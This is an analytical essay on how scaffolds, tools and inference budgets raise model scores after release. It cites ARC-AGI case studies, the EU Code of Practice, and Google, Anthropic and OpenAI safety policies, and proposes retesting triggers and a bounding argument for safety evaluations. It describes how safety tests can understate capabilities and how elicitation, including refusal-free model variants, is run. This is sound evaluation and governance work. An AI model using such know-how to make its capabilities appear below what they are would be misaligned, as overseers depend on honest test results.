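When asked directly, GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the public ARC-AGI tasks and 5 percent of a partly private set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). About a month after the model's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it to solve 50 percent of a set of 100 public tasks (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024).

GPT-4o received each task as an image and as several text descriptions, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. It then wrote about 5,000 short Python programs per task, each a guess at the rule. Greenblatt ran them all on the example pairs and picked the 12 most promising. He showed GPT-4o what each had produced and asked for corrections, which yielded about 3,000 more programs. A majority vote among the programs that reproduced every example decided which answers to submit. The project took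 six days and about $40,000 in usage charges, including trial runs.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, but the method's design mattered more. The method solved 37 percent of the tasks before the correction step. Greenblatt estimated that, without corrections, his first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs per task to reach 50 percent, nearly 190 times as many as he used.

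Commenters pointed out that an older, specialized system had scored about as well on the public tasks, and Greenblatt agreed that he should not have claimed a record. They also noted that GPT-4o had probably seen these tasks in training. Neither point explains the improvement, because GPT-4o had scored 9 percent on the public tasks with the same weights when prompted directly.

### Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025

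ARC Prize (2025) verified that a system from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, while the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq used a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, receives feedback on it and revises it. The company announced preliminary results on November 20, two days after *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) discussed the model's first ARC scores.

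TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's high-effort tier, scored 45 percent at $77.16 per task. An outside scaffold around the standard model therefore beat Google's premium tier at less than half the price. A safety test of Deep Think alone would not have covered the strongest system that customers could build from Google's models.

Poetiq later reported a score of 75 percent with GPT-5.2, without adapting its system to that model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also reports that one observer doubts the approach would transfer to practical work.

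### Three models on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a human scores only 25 percent, so part of a large rise in the score can come from taking fewer actions. ARC Prize keeps its official scaffold minimal, with one short prompt and no added tools, because it wants to measure models rather than the engineering around them.

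On March 25, 2026, the day the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the company Symbolica reported a score of 36.08 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a cost of $1,005. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares this with 0.25 percent for the plain model at a cost of $8,900. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Symbolica's score is unverified and comes from the 25 public games, while the plain model's score apparently comes from harder private games. Symbolica (2026) had used Opus 4.6 on an older benchmark by February 10, so the model had been out for at least six weeks when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and Anthropic could not have run a test that did not exist before the model's release.

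ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a scaffold that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) describes the company's rerun, which kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, as OpenAI's own products do. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

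Four weeks later, Bedi (2026), an outsider, reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that the same model scored 96.15 percent when it had a Python workspace and wrote itself a manual for each game as it played. OpenAI's rerun had corrected a real fault in the test but produced less than a third of Bedi's improvement.

Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in ARC Prize's test. NVIDIA got 100 percent on the public games with a scaffold that keeps notes over long runs and uses a supervisor to redirect the agent when it gets stuck. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result with basic file and command-line tools, and *VISTA* (2026) reports 100 percent with a third scaffold. NVIDIA cautions that the reasoning settings and test conditions differed, so the 70-point gap does not measure its scaffold's contribution.

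| Model and outsider | Earlier score | New score | Cost of new result | Delay after release | Developer's retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Greenblatt | 9% | 50% | About $40,000, with trial runs | About a month | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq | 31% | 54% | $31 per task | Two days | None mentioned |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Symbolica | 0.25% | 36.08% | $1,005 | At least six weeks | None mentioned |
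| GPT-5.6 Sol, Bedi | 13.3% | 96.15% | Not stated | At least 27 days | 38.3%, before Bedi's result |
| Claude Opus 5, NVIDIA | About 30% | 100% | Not stated | Not stated | None mentioned |

"None mentioned" means only that the accounts of these results describe no retest by the developer.

Perfect scores on the public games should be treated with caution, because *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, came with a program that scores 100 percent by replaying recorded human games. ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the private games provide better evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing old messages raised its score at maximum effort from 62.7 to 98.6 percent, while the cost fell from $26,098 to $17,332. At low effort, the score rose from 17.5 to 98.0 percent. ARC Prize now reports results with and without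 these changes.

Greenblatt and Poetiq spent heavily to achieve their gains, but the better configuration of Astra cost less than the plain one. Developers therefore cannot rely on high costs to keep the strongest configurations rare.

### What case reports leave out

People announce the scaffolds that worked, so a published gain may be partly or wholly luck. Suppose 100 teams each try a useless scaffold on a different random set of 100 tasks, with a model that solves half of all such tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of the 100 scores will typically be about 62 or 63 percent. If only that team publishes, readers see a gain of 12 or 13 points that is entirely due to chance. Luck of this kind can't explain Greenblatt's 41-point gain, but without a record of failures nobody can estimate how often a serious attempt succeeds.

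ARC-AGI also favors large gains because its baselines are deliberately plain, its examples or games give the agent feedback, and its prize money attracts skilled people. METR compared commercial coding products with a baseline of simple agent loops, which already suited the models, and found no clear difference.

Gains can also fail to carry over between similar tasks. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. None of the tasks in these cases is dangerous, so although the results show that a published score can be far too low, they don't show that any developer's safety assessment was wrong.

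### A trigger for testing again

A developer cannot rerun its safety tests for every claim posted online, but it can decide in advance which claims require it to act. The numbers proposed here are based on judgment.

A result should count as a finding if someone obtained it from the released weights, in a configuration that an ordinary customer could build, and supplied enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, including the number of attempts and the total cost. The result should also hold on tasks the builder had not seen, either in the original test or when the developer repeats it. The rules of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* similarly require entries to be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize does not verify most entries.

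How large a gain must be to matter depends on the kind of test. On a test of a dangerous capability, a gain that closes half the gap between the developer's score and its warning level should be enough. If the developer scored 40 and the warning level is 60, an outside score of 50 would qualify. On a general test, the gain should bring the model level with a newer or higher-tier one that the developer would assess separately. On either kind of test, the gain must also be larger than chance would explain. With 100 tasks and scores near 50 percent, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain below 14 points could easily be luck.

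The developer should be responsible for noticing stronger results found by outsiders, because it knows which of its tests came closest to a threshold. It would need staff who follow the main leaderboards and an address where outsiders and regulators can send results. It should be presumed to know about a prominent result a week after publication, because otherwise it could avoid the duty by not looking.

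Two weeks is a reasonable time for the developer to decide whether a finding qualifies, and six weeks from the same start date is reasonable for finishing targeted tests. Customers already have the model, so delay is riskier than before a launch. If the reported performance already crosses a danger threshold, the developer should tighten usage limits or filters while it investigates.

The developer should first repeat the dangerous-capability tests in which the model came closest to reaching the threshold, using the new method wherever it can work. It should also retest any safeguards that the method might weaken. A full assessment would follow only if one of these results reached a warning level.

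### The trigger applied to Poetiq's result

Poetiq's result would have qualified as a finding. ARC Prize had verified it on partly private tasks, Poetiq had released the code, and Google had not changed the weights. The 23-point gain put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Deep Think. Google had considered the previous version of Deep Think different enough to need separate dangerous-capability tests.

The verification was public by December 9, 2025. Counting from that date, Google would have had until December 23 to accept the finding and until January 20, 2026 to finish the targeted tests. The finding alone would not have required a full assessment, because grid puzzles are harmless.

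Refinement loops need feedback, which hacking challenges provide. Google would therefore have rerun its cybersecurity challenges with such a loop and perhaps 38 times the usual budget. One hundred attempts would cost $3,100 at Poetiq's price per puzzle, though hacking runs are longer and would cost more. Biology questions would be a lower priority unless the loop could check its answers.

Symbolica's result would not have qualified at first, because it came only from public games. Anthropic would have had two weeks to find out whether the result held up on other games.

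### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice contains much of this trigger but not its numbers. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models.

Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities after release. Its examples include public leaderboards, community tests, and monitoring forums and software repositories, where outsiders often publish evidence of stronger performance. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The access requirement does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than,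 an accepted reference model.

The measure does not specify how much free use is adequate. An evaluator who wanted to repeat Greenblatt's project would need about $40,000 worth.

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Point 5 gives the example of developments that cast doubt on earlier tests or materially improve evaluation methods. An outside discovery can therefore require an update even if the developer has changed nothing. The update requires a full risk assessment, though the company can reuse parts that still hold. The company need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds. A better way to solve puzzles would not require an update unless it weakened the case for accepting the model's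 risks.

Companies must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is ambiguous because "capabilities" could mean everything the weights could ever do or what customers can get from the model in practice. Poetiq's result did not change Gemini 3 Pro's capabilities in the first sense, but it changed them a great deal in the second.

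A developer could remove much of the doubt by including a numerical trigger in its report. The Code already requires the report to list foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would fail, and the trigger could be one of them.

OpenAI reran ARC-AGI-3 in response to a misleading score, although it had no legal duty to do so. In its post, the company advises outside evaluators on which settings to use but does not commit to repeating dangerous-capability tests when outsiders find a stronger configuration.

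### Whether to publish stronger methods

One commenter urged Greenblatt to consider deleting his post, arguing that elicitation makes models more capable whatever its purpose. Greenblatt replied that he had weighed this and thought the main danger was hype. He wrote that he would not have published if he had expected the work to speed up AI progress substantially.

His argument for openness was that expensive results give early warning, since a method that costs ten times as much as human labor today will probably cost far less within a few years. Consistent with this, OpenAI's o3 later performed about as well as typical paid online workers on partly private ARC tasks, for around $20 per task.

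Other critics argue that people who test AI in public create false confidence if they elicit capabilities poorly, and give developers better methods if they do it well. Developers would probably find many of these methods anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* traces OpenAI's o1 to outside work on step-by-step prompting, and predicts that the most general ideas will keep moving from independent researchers into commercial models. Publishing the methods can still make this happen sooner, and also makes them available to people who use models that no company monitors.

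Bedi's experiment shows how much a published file can improve a model's performance. With manuals written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 percent, and that of GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, rose from 7.92 to 83.46 percent. The manuals covered those particular games, so they didn't give the models any general skill. But similar notes on a dangerous task could help a weaker model get past the steps where it usually fails, and nobody could withdraw the notes once they were published.

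Publishing the code therefore makes sense for harmless benchmarks, where it lets others check the result. For dangerous tasks, evaluators could publish the size and cost of the gain and give the prompts, notes and code only to the developer and regulators. Withholding these details would make public scrutiny harder, so an independent body would need access too.

The Code takes a similar approach to the evaluators it protects. A company may not delay or block their findings for more than 30 business days (six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Six weeks would give a developer time to finish the targeted tests before the method became public.

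## How laws and company policies decide that a model has changed

Developers plan most upgrades themselves, although they sometimes learn of a stronger configuration from a leaderboard. A company that wants to add a browser or raise a token budget can check beforehand whether the rules count this as a change to the model. The answer depends on the wording of each law or policy and, in the European Union, on who makes the upgrade.

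### The one-third criterion for companies that adapt a model

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models.

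Because a significant change is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicative criterion. The adapter becomes a provider if

*M*/*C* > 1/3

where *M* is the training compute used for the modification and *C* is the training compute of the original model. An adapter that cannot find out or estimate *C* uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

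The Commission approximates the training compute of many language models as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Further training of the whole model leaves *P* the same, so the ratio of the compute used for the modification to the original training compute equals the ratio of new tokens to original tokens. A company adapting a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed it for now and described the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

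A new scaffold can never cross the threshold, because it uses no training compute. For most models, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk it counts more, including computation used to generate private training data, but it still doesn't count running a finished model for a customer. *M* is therefore zero for a scaffold, a browser, a document store or a larger token budget, however much the system improves. Developers also don't have to count the training of auxiliary models, so the reward model that METR trained for its 2024 scaffold would have added nothing to the total.

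Further training at the one-third threshold brings the total to 4/3 of the original compute. An upgrade with a compute-equivalent gain above about 1.33 should therefore help more than that training, provided whoever adapts the model trains it about as efficiently as the original developer did. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain far above 1.33 for the LATS scaffold, yet LATS counts as zero under the criterion.

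The European Commission's test concerns modifications of the model, although the criterion is only an indicator and a scaffold that doubles a model's score seems to change its capabilities significantly. A company that builds a product around someone else's unaltered model is normally the provider of an AI system and has different duties. The Commission is more definite in its published answers to common questions, where it says that adapters become providers of the model "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

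### Upgrades by the original developer

The European Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and covers everything the original developer does to the model afterwards, including further training. An upgrade by that developer therefore does not create a new model, whether or not the weights change. The developer must still assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

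This definition has an odd effect on deadlines. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that later deadline to a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If OpenAI had given o3 new tools in 2026, the upgraded product would apparently have kept the later deadline, while a weaker model first released in 2026 would have had to comply immediately.

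Expected tool use also matters when a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP argues that the model nevertheless lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission strongly advises including information such as expected tool use in that argument. If the Commission accepts the argument and the underlying facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. A developer that won its exemption by describing a model without tools would probably have to notify the Commission again before adding them.

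### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and grading students. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one.

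*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's preamble gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, so adding a scaffold or a browser can count as a substantial modification even though the weights stay the same.

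A chemistry tutor that only answers questions would probably not be high-risk. It would be high-risk if a school used it to grade students. Adding a browser that wasn't originally planned could then require a new assessment, for instance if it made the tutor easier to attack.

Under this definition, a change that the provider planned and covered in the original assessment is not a substantial modification, so changes can be approved in advance. The Act expressly applies this to systems that continue to learn after release, much as the FDA's change plans do for retraining. The definition is also broad enough to cover adding a browser, if it was planned and assessed in this way. But most general-purpose assistants and coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so the rule does not apply to them, however capable they become.

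### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice deals much more directly with upgrades that leave a model's weights unchanged. Under its glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". In rules about risk, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. It means a single version in rules that compare two models.

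Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The suggested triggers include time, training compute, inference compute and affordances. A company could repeat its automated tests whenever it doubles the token limit, for example. If it instead chose triggers based only on dates and training, a new tool would not lead to a lighter test until the next date.

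Measure 7.6 is stricter. It requires an updated report when the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. One listed ground is a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, and the examples include "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems. Neither ground mentions scaffolds or retrieval, but a scaffold that raises a model's score on a hacking test by 20 points changes its capabilities, and a new document store changes how it is integrated.

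The deadline for the updated report depends on who makes the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model and puts the new version on the market, it must finish the report and the full risk assessment behind it before release. Adding a browser appears to count as such a change, because a version with different tools is still a version of the model. If a customer adds the browser, the developer may learn about it only later, and the looser deadline for outside discoveries then applies.

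A company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it promptly supplies an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore receive the complete evidence about a new tool three weeks after customers get the tool.

Much depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not define with numbers. A developer could argue that adding a browser changes nothing material, and it would have evidence for this if its earlier tests already included one. Another developer could make the same argument without any such tests, only because a browser seems unlikely to matter.

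### "Similarly safe" models

The Code relaxes some duties, such as independent outside testing and six-monthly reports, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has passed a full assessment or one that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code. In either case, the company must know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Because each comparison is between single versions, a company could use the old configuration of a model as the reference for the new one.

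Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new version to cause the harm in question. The new version must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase risk materially.

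An honest comparison would exclude most significant upgrades that leave the weights unchanged, because they raise benchmark scores. But the result depends on how the company runs the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, for example, nearly doubled when the model was run in Claude Code. A company that tested the old and new products in the same weak scaffold would find no difference, since the weights are the same.

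The condition on known differences also omits affordances, which the Code usually lists next to capabilities and propensities. The exemption also requires that the company have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, so a new tool could still rule it out. But a company that read only the list of differences could overlook the new tool.

A reference model can also lose its status, and the company then has six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped. If an outsider discovered a much stronger configuration of the reference model, this could affect every version that relied on that model.

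### Measuring the change in behavior

Training compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the model before and after a modification and measuring the difference in behavior. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned their study to explore an alternative to training compute, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

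Their preferred method gives the model a capability level in each of four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

where the *a*s are the levels before the change and the *b*s the levels after it. Suppose one upgrade raises the first level by 1 and a later one raises the second level by 1. Each upgrade has a distance of 1 from the version before it, but the final version has a distance of 2 from the original. With a limit of 1.5, a regulator would detect the combined change only by comparing the final version with the original. A measure based on the largest single difference would give 1 in every case and miss it.

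The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If both versions answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

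These methods can give opposite results. A modified model might give the same answers as before to every easy and moderately hard question, but succeed at a level of difficulty where the original failed. Few answers would change, but the capability level would rise. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor capability levels for general-purpose models because they depend less on the choice of questions. However, four broad levels could miss an improvement limited to a few dangerous skills. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave propensities for later work and set no threshold, which they regard as a policy decision.

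Either method could detect an upgrade that leaves the weights unchanged if evaluators tested the model with its new tools and scaffold, but the study concerns changes to the model itself. It classes better prompting, scaffolding, tool use and choosing among several answers as techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", though they may improve performance. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise regard ChatGPT's memory of its users as a change in the model's input, although it might count as adapting the AI system. They do not settle how much system-level components should matter to a regulator.

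They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict reliably how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. This weakens the case for approving retraining in advance based only on how much is done, since a cap on training compute would not limit how much the behavior changes.

### When company policies require new tests

Companies' voluntary safety policies often apply worldwide and cover upgrades that no law mentions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 such policies and found that nine address when or how often to test models. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions of their policies used in that comparison.

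Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a dangerous-capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. This test does not require the weights to have changed.

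The procedure for detecting such improvements is narrower. Google checks for a material change in capability "upon the completion of a post-training run", using the model's origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. Giving a model a new browser or more inference compute involves no such run, so it does not by itself trigger a scheduled check. Google tries to compensate by running its original tests with scaffolding and inference compute similar to what people will probably use with the model. It also monitors models after release, and relies on that monitoring to detect gains from a scaffold that turns out much stronger than it expected.

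The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analyzed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

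Anthropic's policy defines its danger thresholds in terms of "AI systems", which could include tools and scaffolds, but both triggers for a separate analysis depend on deploying a model. If Anthropic puts an existing model into a much stronger agent product the day after a Risk Report, the next scheduled report could be six months away. The policy requires Anthropic to keep its safeguards in line with its reports or record noteworthy departures, so Anthropic would have to report a weakened filter, but that rule does not cover a new tool.

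Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were better suited to upgrades that don't change a model's weights. They called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated, even without a new model. Better prompts and scaffolds would have counted, though the policy measured them in months because Anthropic had no good way to measure their effect.

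OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the broadest wording of the three. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier. They also include significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Adding a browser or a parallel reasoning mode can meet this description without changing the weights. But OpenAI decides whether the earlier reports still apply, and the framework sets no number of tokens or points for making that decision.

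According to *Common Elements*, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help. Testing the model only in a chat window could not rule out this capability.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said its approach was still based on the older Preparedness Framework.

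Companies can also rewrite these definitions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A regulator that relied on a company's definition of a changed model would need to specify which version it meant.

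### California, New York and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A scaffold does not count toward this total or the European thresholds, so adding one does not bring a smaller model under the California law.

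Once a model is covered, its developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company could meet this requirement whether it counts new tools as a substantial modification or only further training. Google's 2026 framework uses the words "substantial modification", apparently in response to this requirement.

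The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. These reviews would have covered gains from scaffolds and tools, though up to a year late. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it much closer to California's law, so developers' own definitions are likely to matter in New York as well.

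Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Unless those standards define when a system has changed, auditors will have to use each company's own definition.

### Evidence that companies follow the texts

These texts don't show what companies do in practice, and outsiders can check very little of it. Under the Code, companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company may therefore have updated its report before adding a tool without the public being able to tell. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on August 2, 2026.

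OpenAI's Pro tiers offer the clearest public evidence of how a company's policy treats added inference compute. OpenAI relied on o3's results for o3-pro, but two months later it repeated its biology tests for GPT-5 Pro. The same framework was in force both times, so its wording alone did not determine how much OpenAI tested.

The evidence about tools is less clear, because ChatGPT agent had newly trained weights as well as new tools. Reusing that agent's system card for Atlas would be consistent with the framework if OpenAI had considered the logged-in browser and concluded that the card still applied, but its announcement did not describe such an analysis.

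Anthropic announced no separate assessment for Cowork, and its current policy would not have required one unless the release included a significantly more capable model. The company may have tested Cowork without announcing it, but customers and outside researchers have to trust its judgment.

The table shows whether each text counts an upgrade as a change when the weights stay the same. "If material" means the company must first judge how large the effect is.

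| Text | New tools | New scaffold | Larger budget | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third criterion, for adapters | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test; new software architecture is an example | Same test | Same test |
| Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | If material; named in the text | If material, through capabilities or integration | If material; named in the text | If material, through tools or integration |
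| California's SB 53 | Developer defines | Developer defines | Developer defines | Developer defines |
| Google DeepMind | If material; no scheduled check | If material; no scheduled check | If material; no scheduled check | If material; no scheduled check |
| Anthropic | No separate trigger; next Risk Report | No separate trigger; next Risk Report | No separate trigger; next Risk Report | No separate trigger; next Risk Report |
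| OpenAI | If earlier reports no longer apply | If it substantially advances the frontier or earlier reports no longer apply | If earlier reports no longer apply | If earlier reports no longer apply |

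## Testing the strongest configuration to cover the rest

If the original tests had already covered the model with a browser, it would matter much less whether a law or policy counts a new browser as a change. A developer that offers six effort settings, four scaffolds and twelve optional tools has nearly 100,000 possible configurations, far too many to test one by one. It can instead test the most dangerous configuration its testers can build and treat all the others as covered. This reasoning depends on four premises, and evidence from real tests casts some doubt on each.

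### The bounding argument

Let K be the set of configurations that an approval should cover, R(S) the risk from configuration S for one kind of harm, and τ the level at which that risk becomes unacceptable. If

max R(S) < τ, taken over every S in K,

then every configuration in the set is acceptable, because none can exceed the maximum.

Nobody can measure R(S) directly for something like a biological attack. A tester runs some of the configurations on a test and records the highest score, M. Suppose that no configuration in the set would score above M + ε, and that a system scoring *x* poses a risk of at most f(*x*), where f never falls as *x* rises. The whole set is then acceptable if

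f(M + ε) < τ

This conclusion depends on the following premises:

1. The developer has described the set well enough to tell whether a given configuration belongs to it.
2. The tester's search came within ε of the true maximum.
3. The test tracks the harm, so that f(*x*) really is an upper limit on the risk.
4. The set does not grow after the test.

A less capable configuration may be riskier than the most capable one if it refuses fewer harmful requests. Testers can avoid searching for the configuration that refuses least by testing a version of the model trained never to refuse. This gives a safe but loose upper bound on the share of harmful requests a configuration would complete. For example, a configuration that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and succeeds at 60 percent of the rest completes only 3 percent of all harmful requests, but the bound would be 60 percent.

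### Describing the set

A developer can define the set of configurations the test covers with a list, such as three named scaffolds and five named tools. It can instead set limits, such as any program that gives the model only those five tools and at most 10 million tokens per task. A list is easier to test but leaves out every new scaffold. Limits include new scaffolds, so the tester has to search among programs that nobody has written yet. If someone publishes a much better scaffold a month after the test, a developer that used a list needs a new test, while a developer that used limits learns that its search missed the strongest configuration.

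The description also has to match what the developer can enforce. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cap tokens and switch off its own browser tool, but it doesn't control the programs that customers write around the model. Once people can download the weights, the developer can't enforce any limits, so the set includes every tool, scaffold and fine-tuned version that anyone could build.

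Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers, at a minimum, to test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they plan or are considering for it. They must also match the systems that people already build on similar models, if they know of those systems and can't rule out similar use. A company that releases a coding model without an agent product would therefore have to test it in something like the coding agents already on the market.

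### Replacing users with a stronger tester

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a test can cover people the developer has never met. The developer replaces the untrusted users with a "bounding adversary", a test team at least as capable as those users. If the team can't get the model to do something dangerous, the users presumably can't either. Checking this claim mostly means comparing the two groups' labor and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and is probably more skilled.

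Appendix 3.2 similarly requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. It calls for adapting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and for using fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The Code also suggests that 20 business days or more is enough time for most tests.

Comparing teams works less well when many people try different methods and publish the best one. The outsiders who raised ARC-AGI scores were no better staffed than the developers, but they needed only one good idea. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large improvement within a week. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and recommends that another team later test this by trying to improve them.

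METR's guidelines also divide a model's failures into three kinds. Some are spurious, such as a refusal, a badly formatted prompt or an answer submitted without checking when most of the token budget remains. Evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Others are real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to overcome these on practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final score. The third kind are trade-offs, such as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Fixing such a failure on one task might harm performance on another, so evaluators may either correct it or treat it as a real limit.

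This procedure lets evaluators estimate what moderate further effort could achieve without doing all of that work. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a complete evaluation this way.

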